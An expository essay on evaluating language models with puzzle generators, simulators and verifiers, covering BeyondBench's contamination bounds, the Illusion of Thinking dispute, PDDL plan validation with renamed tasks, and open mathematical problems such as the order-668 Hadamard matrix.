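BeyondBench's main defence against contamination is the number of puzzles it can generate. Suppose that a generator can produce M different puzzles, all equally likely, and that the training data contain C items. Even if every one of those items were a different puzzle from this generator, the chance that a new puzzle matches one of them would be at most

C / M.

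Srivastava and colleagues assume fewer than 10¹² items and want a chance below 10⁻³. This requires

M ≥ 10¹² / 10⁻³ = 10¹⁵,

which is the number of puzzles they say each task exceeds.

The bound is for one puzzle, and open models were tested on 1,000 per variation. In the worst case, the expected number of repeats is 1,000 × 10⁻³ = 1. In that case, the paper's formula for fixed benchmarks gives a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) of at least one repeat. One repeat in 1,000 puzzles can change a score by only 0.1 percentage points.

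The assumption about M is harder to defend. For Tower of Hanoi, the paper lists 3 to 12 disks, random starting positions and peg labels from a 26-character alphabet, and gives a total above 10¹⁸. But the size rule fixes the order of the disks on each peg, so a position depends only on which peg each disk is on, and n disks have 3ⁿ positions. Adding these up for 3 to 12 disks gives 797,148 positions. Three different letters can label the pegs in 15,600 ways, which brings the total to about 1.2 × 10¹⁰. With 10¹² training items, the bound on the chance of a repeat is then above 1, so it is uninformative. Randomizing the goal position too would raise the total to about 5 × 10¹⁵, but a factor of 15,600 in that total comes from relabelling the pegs, which does not change how to solve the puzzle.

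The error may come from counting random seeds, the numbers that determine a generator's random choices. The paper's formula counts combinations of settings and seeds, but many seeds can lead to the same puzzle. N-Queens has a similar problem, because boards of size 4 to 12 give only nine puzzles and any others must come from optional starting constraints. The paper says in one place that every hard task exceeds 10³⁰ puzzles, but in another that N-Queens and Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula) each exceed 10¹², and a count of 10¹² would make the bound 1.

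Some puzzles are more likely than others to be in training data. Websites and textbooks usually start Tower of Hanoi with all the disks on one peg, rarely in a random position. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that popular items, duplicates and paraphrases make overlap more likely than the uniform formula predicts.

The published seed is a more practical weakness. The main results all use seed 42, and the code is public, so anyone can generate the test puzzles and train on them, which turns BeyondBench into a fixed benchmark for that developer. Drawing a new seed after the model's training ends would solve the problem with almost no extra work. Evaluators could also test for leaks by publishing the puzzles from some seeds, keeping other seeds secret, and comparing later models' scores on the two sets. Because the same generator makes both sets, a gap larger than chance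 would suggest that the model had memorised puzzles.

### New numbers in a known problem

The calculation covers only exact repeats, but a familiar pattern is enough for distributional contamination. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for familiarity by regenerating known mathematics problems. A language model turned each problem into a template with blanks, a generator that fills in the blanks, and code that checks whether the values make sense and computes the answer. The paper calls this code a verifier, but it runs before the tested model answers and produces an answer key.

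In a 2024 AIME problem, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves all the blue corners to positions that were originally red. Gemini 3 Pro solved it but got the regenerated version, which has 12 corners, wrong. It correctly handled the cases with up to four corners of the colour being moved, which are the only cases needed for the octagon, but made a mistake with five.

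Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a memorised pattern breaking down, but the new problem could also be harder. It has 4,096 colourings instead of 256 and adds cases with five and six corners. A lower score on regenerated problems therefore reflects both lost familiarity and added difficulty.

A model may score lower on regenerated problems because they are harder or because it knew the originals, and comparing two years of AIME helps to separate these explanations. Cheng and colleagues regenerated the 2024 and 2025 problems by the same procedure. GPT-5.1, set to high reasoning effort, lost 16.7 points on the 2024 problems and only 0.3 on the 2025 ones. If regeneration had simply made the problems harder, scores should have fallen in both years. More likely, the model knew the older problems better. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 16.7 points is five problems, and a few that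 happened to become much harder could account for a good part of the gap.

Regeneration can also remove faulty answers. Cheng and colleagues counted the problems that both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in the GSM8K test set, which has 1,319 school-level word problems. They assumed that two strong models would both fail such easy problems mainly when the question or its answer was wrong. After regeneration, the share that both models failed fell from 2.12% to 0.76%, or from about 28 problems to 10.

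Writing the code cost about $100 for the GSM8K test problems and about $3,000 for 270 harder problems, after which new versions cost almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues also changed the mathematics of some problems to make them harder, and the best models solved about half of these. However, a mistake in the code for one problem gives every version of that problem a wrong answer.

### Training on the generator

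Anyone with a public generator and checker can produce unlimited practice material. Reasoning Gym, a 2025 library of more than 100 puzzle generators with matching checkers, exists largely to supply puzzles and grade answers for reinforcement learning.

Srivastava and colleagues measured how much such practice helps on BeyondBench. They generated 66,000 puzzles from seed 123, trained five models on them and tested the models on puzzles from seed 42. The best training method raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall score from 36.1% to 57.4%, with gains of 28 points on the easy suite, 38 on the medium and 12 on the hard. That put it ahead of Qwen2.5-72B, which is ten times its size and scored 53.4% without this practice.

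They present this as evidence that the benchmark resists contamination, because training directly on the test questions of MATH, a fixed benchmark, raised a model's score from 52.4% to 97.8%. In their view, a model that improves on puzzles it hasn't seen has learned to solve them, which is what the benchmark should measure. That is fair if the question is whether a model can solve Sudoku. If people use the score as a sign of general reasoning ability, a 21-point gain from practising the test format is a large distortion. Comparing scores on public and secret seeds would not detect it, because practice raises both.

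Srivastava and colleagues' explanation for the smaller gains on hard puzzles, that the puzzles are NP-complete, is also doubtful. NP-completeness concerns how a problem's difficulty grows with its size. Nobody knows a method that solves NP-complete problems quickly at every size, but an ordinary computer solves a 9-by-9 Sudoku in well under a second. Standard Tower of Hanoi isn't NP-complete, since a short program can list the moves directly. The small models may just have needed more practice or a better training method.

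### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee and colleagues used generated puzzles to study reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate work before they answer. They wanted to raise the difficulty step by step without changing the rules, which fixed mathematics benchmarks do not allow. Besides Tower of Hanoi, they used three puzzles:

- **Checker Jumping:** n red and n blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty space between them, and must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
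- **River Crossing:** n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a boat that holds k people, and no actor may be with another agent unless his own is present.
- **Blocks World:** the model must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving one top block at a time.

Each model gave 25 answers at each puzzle size. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* explains that an answer counted as correct only if the whole solution was correct. The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, versions of them that answer without the intermediate work, and OpenAI's o3-mini.

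On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better at medium sizes, but the accuracy of both fell to almost zero at larger sizes. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the method for solving Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop problem-solving skills that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

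The paper appeared in June 2025 and the newspapers picked it up. Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment for which he credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. The experiment used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs. The puzzle has a solution only if

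k ≥ 4 or n ≤ 2k − 1,

so a boat for three can carry at most five pairs across. From six pairs on, every model scored zero because there was nothing to find.

The simulator correctly rejected every list of moves it received for these puzzles, because they had no solution. But a model that recognised a puzzle as impossible had no way to pass. A simulator only checks proposed solutions, so the generator needs a separate test for whether a solution exists. That test would have been easy to run. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, which makes 2¹³ = 8,192 positions, and a computer can search them all in a fraction of a second. BeyondBench includes such a test and skips any puzzle for which its solver finds no solution.

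In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They wrote that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" there, which understates the problem, since those puzzles have no solution. They also pointed out, correctly, that most models already failed at three pairs, where the boat holds two and a solution takes only 11 crossings. The error therefore inflated the number of failures but did not cause the collapse.

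Lawsen's objection about output length was weaker. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each one has a maximum length of output. He argued that long solutions did not fit. At about ten tokens per move, n disks take roughly

10 × (2ⁿ − 1)

tokens. The limit in Apple's tests was 64,000, which leaves room for 12 disks (40,950 tokens) but not for 13 (81,910). Failures on 13 or more disks therefore prove nothing about reasoning, and the revised version leaves those sizes out.

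But the models failed long before they reached that limit. An eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, or after about 400 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes Tower of Hanoi tests with a 30,000-token limit in which no answer was cut short.

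An earlier version of Lawsen's comment used a formula that greatly overestimated the length of the answers. After correcting it, he accepted that the collapse came well before the limit and argued instead that models choose to stop. Some models did write remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early can explain why a list of moves is incomplete, but it can't explain why a model made an illegal move.

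In a small trial, he also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they were nearly always right. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so this is weak evidence of reasoning, but it does show that the models knew the method. Apple found that supplying the method did not help, which also suggests that the models weren't failing for lack of it. For these models, the hard part of Tower of Hanoi was carrying out a known procedure hundreds of times without a mistake.

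Lawsen also points out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding a valid solution is easy, while finding the shortest is NP-hard, so a model that followed the prompt may have put effort into a requirement that the simulator didn't check. The simulator could also falsely accept solutions that were longer than the prompt allowed.

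### Reruns on solvable puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For River Crossing, they used only puzzles that have solutions and ran each one ten times. The model reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

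A puzzle with more pairs isn't necessarily harder, because the difficulty also depends on how many people the boat holds. With a boat for four, two complete pairs can cross and one complete pair can bring the boat back. Every actor stays with his own agent, so the rule about other agents is never broken. Repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 99 trips out and 98 back, or 197 crossings. With a boat for three, the pairs have to split up, and few sequences work. The 100-pair result shows that a model can write out a long solution when the pattern is simple, but not that it can plan a difficult one.

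On Tower of Hanoi, Gemini was asked for a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together struggled from four disks on, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution. The limit on the length of a single answer was therefore not the main cause of the failures. But splitting the task does not shorten the whole solution, and a mistake in any part still ruins it.

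GPT-5, released two months after Apple's paper, solved 34.2% of BeyondBench's Tower of Hanoi puzzles without tools and 78.4% when it could run code. Those scores average over different sizes and starting positions, so they are not directly comparable with Apple's. All the models in these experiments are more than a year old, so the sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to what current models can do.

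### How length turns small errors into failure

An all-or-nothing score falls quickly as solutions get longer, even if the model is just as careful at every step. Suppose that it gets each move right with probability q, that mistakes are independent, and that it never recovers from one. Its chance of completing a solution of L moves is

q^L.

Ten disks need 1,023 moves. A model that is right on 99.9% of moves finishes with probability 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. Other sizes and levels of accuracy give:

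| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right | 99.99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

Plotted against the number of disks, each of these columns looks like a collapse, though the model is the same in every row. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can complete solutions about ten times as long, which adds only three disks.

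The same n also gives very different solution lengths in different puzzles. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports that the shortest solution grows exponentially with n in Tower of Hanoi, as (n + 1)² − 1 in Checker Jumping and in proportion to n in Blocks World, while River Crossing has no single formula. With ten checkers of each colour, Checker Jumping takes 120 moves, and a model with 99.9% accuracy on each move would finish 89% of the time.

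Compounding errors explain part of what Apple found. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks in 18.2% of attempts, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, it should solve nine disks about 3% of the time, and its score did collapse at nine. Shojaee and colleagues reject random sampling as the cause, because R1 did no better when they turned off the randomness in its choice of words. But the formula applies to occasional mistakes whether or not randomness causes them.

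A constant error rate does not explain all the results. If first mistakes at eight disks come around move 40, accuracy per move is about 97.5%, and a model that accurate would finish five disks only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at five disks. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Its error rate therefore changed with the size of the puzzle, which supports Apple's view that something besides length was going wrong. Length doesn't explain the River Crossing result either, since Claude made its first error there after about four moves.

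Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models had therefore seen few of them. If so, the comparison between the two puzzles partly measures familiarity, even though a simulator graded both.

BeyondBench reduces the effect of length by leaving out puzzles whose solutions would exceed the model's token limit. For the Tower of Hanoi, it allows about 12 tokens per move and uses at most eight disks for models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, which leaves room for intermediate work. This prevents truncation, but the chance of an error still compounds with each move, and a model with a smaller limit may get easier puzzles.

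A simulator can report where an answer first went wrong as well as whether it passed. On the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, Srivastava and colleagues found that reasoning models typically made their first error at move 89 of 127, and ordinary models at move 23. The pass rate scores all of these failed answers as zero, even though the reasoning models got almost four times as far.

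## Plans checked by a plan validator

Each simulator in Apple's experiments worked for only one puzzle, because its code contained that puzzle's rules. Researchers in automated planning write the rules in a formal language instead, so one verifier, VAL, can check plans for elevators, delivery trucks or planetary rovers. Researchers can also replace all the names in a task without changing the problem, which tests whether a model depends on familiar wording. In 2025, three leading models solved between 6% and 41% fewer tasks after such a change.

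### A planning task in PDDL

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) splits a task into two files. The domain file lists the actions and the predicates, which are the kinds of fact that can be true (such as "x is on y"). Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it adds and deletes. The task file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal.

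Blocksworld, a version of the block-stacking puzzle that Apple used, has a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block. A block is clear if it has no block on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty |
| put-down x | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
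| unstack x y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |
| stack x y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |

If s is the set of facts that are true now, an action a is legal when all its preconditions are in s, and it changes s to

(s − deletes(a)) ∪ adds(a).

A plan is a list of actions. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) call a plan executable if every action is legal when it is taken, and valid if the final state also meets the goal. They first built the validator for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans.

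### Three plans for one task

*PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models by Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), includes a task with four blocks. Red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and blue and orange are on the table. The goal is to have orange on red. VAL checks a four-action plan as follows:

1. **unstack yellow orange.** Yellow is on orange, yellow is clear and the hand is empty, so the action is legal. The hand now holds yellow, and orange is clear.
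2. **put-down yellow.** The hand holds yellow, so this is legal. Yellow is now on the table and the hand is empty.
3. **pick-up orange.** Orange is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty. The hand now holds orange.
4. **stack orange red.** The hand holds orange, and red is clear. Orange is now on red.

The final state contains the goal, so VAL accepts the plan.

A plan that skips the first two actions fails at once. Orange is on the table and the hand is empty, but yellow is still on top of orange, so "orange clear" is false and VAL rejects the plan. VAL, which its web page describes as "The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+", can also suggest a repair. Here the repair would be to make "orange clear" true. A plan that stops after the third action also fails, because orange never reaches red, even though all the plan's actions are legal.

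GPT-4 gave a third plan, with six actions. After moving yellow, it unnecessarily took red off blue and put it on the table. PlanBench had stored the four-action plan, and a program that compared the two would have rejected GPT-4's answer. The validator accepted GPT-4's plan because it checks plans using only the domain file and the task file.

### What VAL does not judge

VAL does not require the shortest plan, so PlanBench has a separate test that also compares the plan's cost with the lowest possible cost. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) measures the excess as an optimality gap,

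(cost of the plan − C\*) / C\*,

where C\* is the lowest possible cost. If every action costs 1, the gap for GPT-4's plan is (6 − 4)/4, or 50%. Someone has to supply C\*, from a formula or a planner that guarantees the shortest plan, so this score needs a stored answer again, although only a number.

VAL also cannot confirm that a task is impossible. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview 100 Blocksworld tasks whose goals could not be met. The model identified 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. Grading by plan validity alone would have failed all 100 answers, including the 27 correct ones, just as Apple's simulator did with River Crossing.

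VAL checks only the files it receives. If the domain file left out the rule that the hand must be empty, VAL would accept plans that break it. Errors can also arise when a program converts a model's answer into PDDL. PlanBench marks an answer wrong if it can't extract a plan, which may cause false rejections. Because o1-preview did not always follow the required format, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini translate its plans before checking them. The grading therefore depended on a language model, although the verifier was still deterministic.

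Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL accepted some invalid plans and crashed on some correct ones. They wrote a new validator, which ran about as fast as VAL, and used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that it matches a formal definition of a valid plan. Such a proof rules out coding errors, but the domain file may still not describe the intended problem. Blocksworld uses only the simplest part of PDDL, so VAL's bugs probably have little effect on the results below.

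### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

PlanBench's main Blocksworld set has 600 tasks with three to five blocks, and each task's shortest solution takes 2 to 16 actions. Most people can solve such tasks, but GPT-4 solved only 210 of the 600, according to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023).

Even those 210 might not have come from planning, because text about picking up and stacking objects is common and a model could continue it plausibly without tracking the blocks. PlanBench therefore includes versions that rename the actions, predicates and objects. Mystery Blocksworld uses misleading words, so that "pick-up" becomes "attack", and another version uses random strings. GPT-4 solved one of the 600 tasks with misleading names and none with random ones.

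The reasoning behind this test is simple. Let ρ be a renaming that gives every name its own replacement. For any task x and plan y,

V(ρ(x), ρ(y)) = V(x, y).

When the names in a planning problem are replaced, every valid plan stays valid and keeps its length once the same replacements are made in it. The verifier needs no change. A model that worked only from the stated rules would therefore get the same score, apart from chance variation, and a larger drop shows that the model relied on familiar wording.

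Angulo and colleagues propose testing for distributional contamination by making harmless changes to a problem, such as renaming. Renaming is a cleaner test than changing the numbers, which can make a problem harder.

A published renaming can end up in training data, so when Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues tested o1-preview, they also made a version with new random strings. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks, 52.8% of the Mystery ones and 37.3% of the newly renamed ones. The drop from 52.8% to 37.3% may mean the old renaming had leaked into the training data, but the new version also had a different prompt format, so the names may not explain the whole difference.

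### Frontier models on competition tasks

PlanBench's tasks are small. For a harder test, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. These included Blocksworld, Miconic (elevators), Transport (deliveries), Sokoban (pushing boxes onto marked squares) and Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts at a gate). They generated 45 new tasks per domain, 360 in all, using the competition's size settings. The Blocksworld tasks had between 5 and 477 blocks.

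Each model received the two PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt per task and no tools. VAL checked every plan. The researchers then repeated the test with random strings in place of all the names. For comparison, they ran LAMA, a classical planning program that searches for a plan using only the PDDL files. LAMA had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

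| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | −6% |

GPT-5 and LAMA solved almost the same number of tasks overall but did well in different domains. GPT-5 solved 50 more tasks than LAMA in two domains, Spanner and Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies), and 49 fewer in five others. Spanner has a simple solution, which is to pick up every tool on the way to the gate. A model may find this solution immediately, while a general search can explore many other moves without finding it.

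Gemini's overall loss was also small only because gains in some domains partly offset large losses in others. With random names it solved 14 fewer Miconic tasks (9 instead of 23) and 13 fewer Childsnack tasks, but nine more Spanner tasks and seven more Blocksworld tasks. Some of this may be chance, since each model tried each task only once, but the Miconic drop is hard to attribute to chance. The 6% figure understates Gemini's sensitivity to names.

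Some of the valid plans had more than 500 actions. If errors are independent, a model must get about 99.86% of actions right to complete a 500-action plan half the time. These models were therefore far more reliable over long sequences than those that failed the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

In a 2026 revision of the study, retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks with ordinary names and 231 with random ones. Two competition-winning planners solved 227 and 234, so the model's result with random names fell between theirs. It was also 27 tasks higher than LAMA's.

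### Why scores fall under renaming

A fall in score shows that wording affects a model's performance, but researchers disagree about why. The model may have memorised how solutions to familiar problems usually go, and fail when the words no longer match. Or it may work from the rules but use the names as an aid, as people do. A reader can tell from "holding" that the hand is full, but has to look up or remember what a random string means. A programmer would also make more mistakes in code whose variables had random names, but those mistakes wouldn't mean that she had memorised the program.

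Memorisation is the better explanation for GPT-4. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), GPT-4 solved about 35% of the tasks with ordinary names but only 10% with the Mystery names, even when the prompt included a translation of them. If GPT-4 had lacked only the meanings, the translation should have helped much more. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a more obvious case, in which a fine-tuned model ignored the new names and answered with the original Blocksworld actions.

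The evidence on reasoning models is more mixed. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, tested DeepSeek R1 on Blocksworld. The model solved 89% of tasks with ordinary names, 56% with random English words and 33% with names from a second model trained to make planners fail. The last figure is close to a worst case, so it is weak evidence of how ordinary renaming affects performance.

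They also asked R1 to work out what the misleading names meant. In a simple navigation task it recovered most of the meanings, and when they rewrote the task using its guesses, it usually planned well. R1 could evidently interpret the rules and produce a plan, but had trouble doing both at once. This supports the view that familiar names help the model, but the rewritten task had familiar wording again, so R1 might have solved it from memory.

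If memorisation were the main cause, scores should fall most in the best-known domains. R1's results in the competition study fit this fairly well. The number of tasks it solved fell from 19 to 3 in Blocksworld and from 10 to 0 in Sokoban, but only from 38 to 34 in Spanner. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on renamed Blocksworld, which is evidence against this explanation.

The effect of renaming also depends on the replacement names. In tests on the rules of games, *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found that renaming lowered performance only mildly. Dictionary words lowered it the most and random strings the least, probably because real words suggest meanings that conflict with the rules. If so, Mystery Blocksworld partly measures how well a model ignores misleading names, and random strings would be the fairer test.

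A random string may split into several tokens, and *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) warns that part of a drop in scores may come from this splitting rather than from lost meaning. A long string is also easier to miscopy, and VAL rejects a plan with a misspelled action even if the plan is otherwise correct.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of Blocksworld's predicates. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% when all were new, as the model wrote more malformed and illegal actions. The illegal actions suggest that it lost track of the blocks, but the malformed ones may only be writing errors. The experiment capped answers at 2,048 tokens. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned at much greater length when the names were random, so a tight cap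 could lower scores even on renamed tasks that the model was able to solve.

The human baseline for Blocksworld used ordinary blocks, so testing people on the renamed tasks would help to settle how large a drop in score is normal. Until then, a 6% drop seems compatible with losing the help of familiar names, but a drop from 210 tasks to one does not.

A small fall doesn't rule out memorisation either, because renaming changes the words but not the structure. Corrêa and colleagues report that models could still recognise domains behind the random strings. A model that recognises Blocksworld can use a method from its training data, such as putting every block on the table, then building stacks from the bottom up. To detect this, an evaluator would have to change the rules, for instance by letting the hand hold two blocks. VAL would need only a new domain file to check those plans.

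### A classical planner as a reference point

A classical planner's score shows how hard a set of tasks is for a method that researchers understand well. The free planner Fast Downward solved all 600 of PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks in about 0.12 seconds each on average, while o1-preview solved 97.8% and took 40 seconds per task. The competition tasks are much harder. LAMA solved only 204 of the 360, so GPT-5's similar total is more impressive than o1-preview's score on Blocksworld.

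The planner LAMA also serves as a check on the renaming. It doesn't use the meaning of names, and its score was 204 both before and after the renaming. If a mistake in the renamed files had made many tasks unsolvable, its score would have dropped.

A model that matches LAMA on these tasks may not match it in general. According to *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026), the competition's designers chose large numbers of objects and possible actions to strain general-purpose planners. LAMA's score also depends on its time and memory limits. It ran on a single processor core, while DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB of memory or more and the GPT-5 runs cost about $100.

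GPT-5 solved three Floortile tasks (robots painting a floor) that LAMA could not, so LAMA's score is not an upper limit. VAL could still confirm GPT-5's plans, whereas a benchmark that took its answer key from LAMA would have had no answers for those tasks.

LAMA uses the preconditions, effects and goal to decide which actions to try, and it draws on decades of research, so it is also not a random baseline. A random baseline could choose blindly among the legal actions. In the four-block task above, it would reach the goal within four actions only once in 54 attempts, and with hundreds of blocks it would almost never succeed. DeepSeek R1 solved 93 renamed tasks, less than half of LAMA's total but probably far more than blind choice would have solved.

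## Unsolved mathematical constructions checked by a program

A program can check a mathematical object that nobody had found before, much as VAL can confirm a plan that no planning program has found. If nobody knows a solution to a problem, the training data can't contain one, so a model can't pass by remembering it. Two benchmarks from 2026, FrontierMath: Open Problems and HorizonMath, collect unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. Models have solved a few of them, including one about Hadamard matrices that mathematicians had been unable to solve for about twenty years.

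### The Hadamard matrix of order 668

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. Its order, n, is the number of rows. One matrix of order 4 has the rows + + + +, + − + −, + + − − and + − − +. To compare two rows, a program multiplies the two entries in each column and adds up the results. For the second and third rows this gives

1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

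The sum is zero exactly when the two rows agree in half of the columns. The verifier accepts a grid if every entry is +1 or −1 and the sum is zero for every pair of rows.

Apart from orders 1 and 2, a Hadamard matrix can exist only if its order is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians have long conjectured that one exists for every multiple of 4, but they have had to find some of these matrices one order at a time. They found one of order 268 in 1985 and one of order 428 about twenty years later, which left 668 as the smallest open case.

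A matrix of order 668 has 668 × 667 / 2 = 222,778 pairs of rows. Comparing every pair takes about 149 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. But the matrix has 668² = 446,224 entries, so there are 2^446,224 ways to fill it, a number with more than 134,000 digits.

Nobody searches all those grids. Mathematicians instead look for matrices with a repeating structure, which a few short sequences determine. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026), in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, describe a design that uses four sequences of 166 signs. Shifting each sequence step by step fills a block of the matrix, and a border four entries wide brings the order to 4 × 166 + 4 = 668. For a sequence a and a shift s, let

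P(s) = a₀aₛ + a₁aₛ₊₁ + … + a₁₆₅aₛ₊₁₆₅,

where positions past the end wrap round to the start. The design works if the four values of P(s) add up to −4 for every shift from 1 to 165. Only 664 signs are now free, but that still leaves about 10²⁰⁰ combinations.

On 12 August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and two collaborators posted Hadamard matrices on X for order 668 and the other 11 open orders below 2000. They credited Anthropic's model Claude with helping. The post contained no proof, and none was needed because a program can check the matrices directly. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita (2026) describes checking the result on a phone with about 20 lines of AI-written code. Egan and colleagues, who specialise in these matrices, confirmed all twelve.

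The post did not explain how the team found the matrices, and checking them doesn't reveal the method. Egan and colleagues looked for traces of it in the matrices and found none at order 668. At five of the larger orders, however, the sequences have an unusually even mix of frequencies, so the search was probably limited to sequences of that kind.

### How FrontierMath: Open Problems works

Epoch AI's benchmark began with 14 problems, presented in *FrontierMath* in January 2026, and grew to 50 by the end of July. It is separate from FrontierMath Tiers 1-4, the benchmark with the faulty answer key.

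Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians judges how much each one matters. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), the aim is to measure how often AI solves problems of a given significance, since a striking result alone doesn't show how many similar problems AI failed to solve. The lowest of the four levels of significance, "moderately interesting", requires a problem that is at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have worked on. The highest, "breakthrough", is for results that most mathematicians would want to know about, even if they work in another field.

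Each problem has its own verifier. Some check one object, such as a polynomial. If a problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, the model must supply an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on a set of numbers for which nobody knows a construction. Other verifiers check for a result that should be impossible without new mathematics, such as factoring integers of a certain size within a time limit.

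Such a verifier can't be tested on a correct solution to the open problem, because none is known yet. Epoch AI instead tests it on variants of the problem with known solutions, and has people and AI models review the code. These tests can show that the verifier accepts some correct answers, but a solution to the open problem might take a form that none of the known solutions has.

An evaluation then goes as follows:

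1. The model receives the problem and the required format. It can run Python, use a command line and search the web, and can write up to a million tokens.
2. Epoch AI runs the model four times on each problem.
3. If the verifier accepts an output, Epoch AI records this on the problem's page.
4. A mathematician examines the solution. Only after the mathematician confirms it does Epoch AI add it to the benchmark's main chart.
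5. Epoch AI retires the problem.

Epoch AI has to retire solved problems because their solutions get published, and a later model with web access could look them up. As a result, it doesn't give each model a percentage score. The benchmark can show that AI has solved a problem of a certain difficulty, but it can't rank two models fairly, because the second never gets an official attempt at problems the first has solved.

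Some retired problems have an obvious successor. The smallest order without a known Hadamard matrix is now 2396, and the same verifier would work for it with only the order changed. For problems that ask for a new record, Epoch AI plans to keep testing models on the next target but not to count the results officially, because people won't have tried as hard to beat the new record as they did the old one.

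### The first AI solution

The first problem that AI solved was about hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a set of points and a list of groups of those points, which may overlap. The task is to construct a hypergraph with as many points as possible. Every point must be in at least one group, and for any selection of the groups, at most n points may be in exactly one of the selected groups.

For n = 4, the largest possible number of points is eight, and these four groups achieve it:

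{A, C, D, E}, {B, C, D, E}, {D, E, F, G}, {D, E, F, H}

There are 15 ways to choose one or more of the groups. The first group alone gives a count of four. The first two together give a count of two, because only points A and B are in exactly one of them. None of the 15 choices gives more than four, so the hypergraph is valid.

In Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, asks for a hypergraph with 66 points for n = 20. The best known construction had 64, and no hypergraph could have more than 71. He chose 66 because a lower target might be too easy and a higher one might have no solution. With 20 groups, a program can check all of the roughly one million (2²⁰) choices of groups. Finding such a hypergraph is much harder. Brian estimated that even for n = 15 and 45 points, a search restricted to promising candidates would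 have to cover about 3 × 10¹⁶³ hypergraphs.

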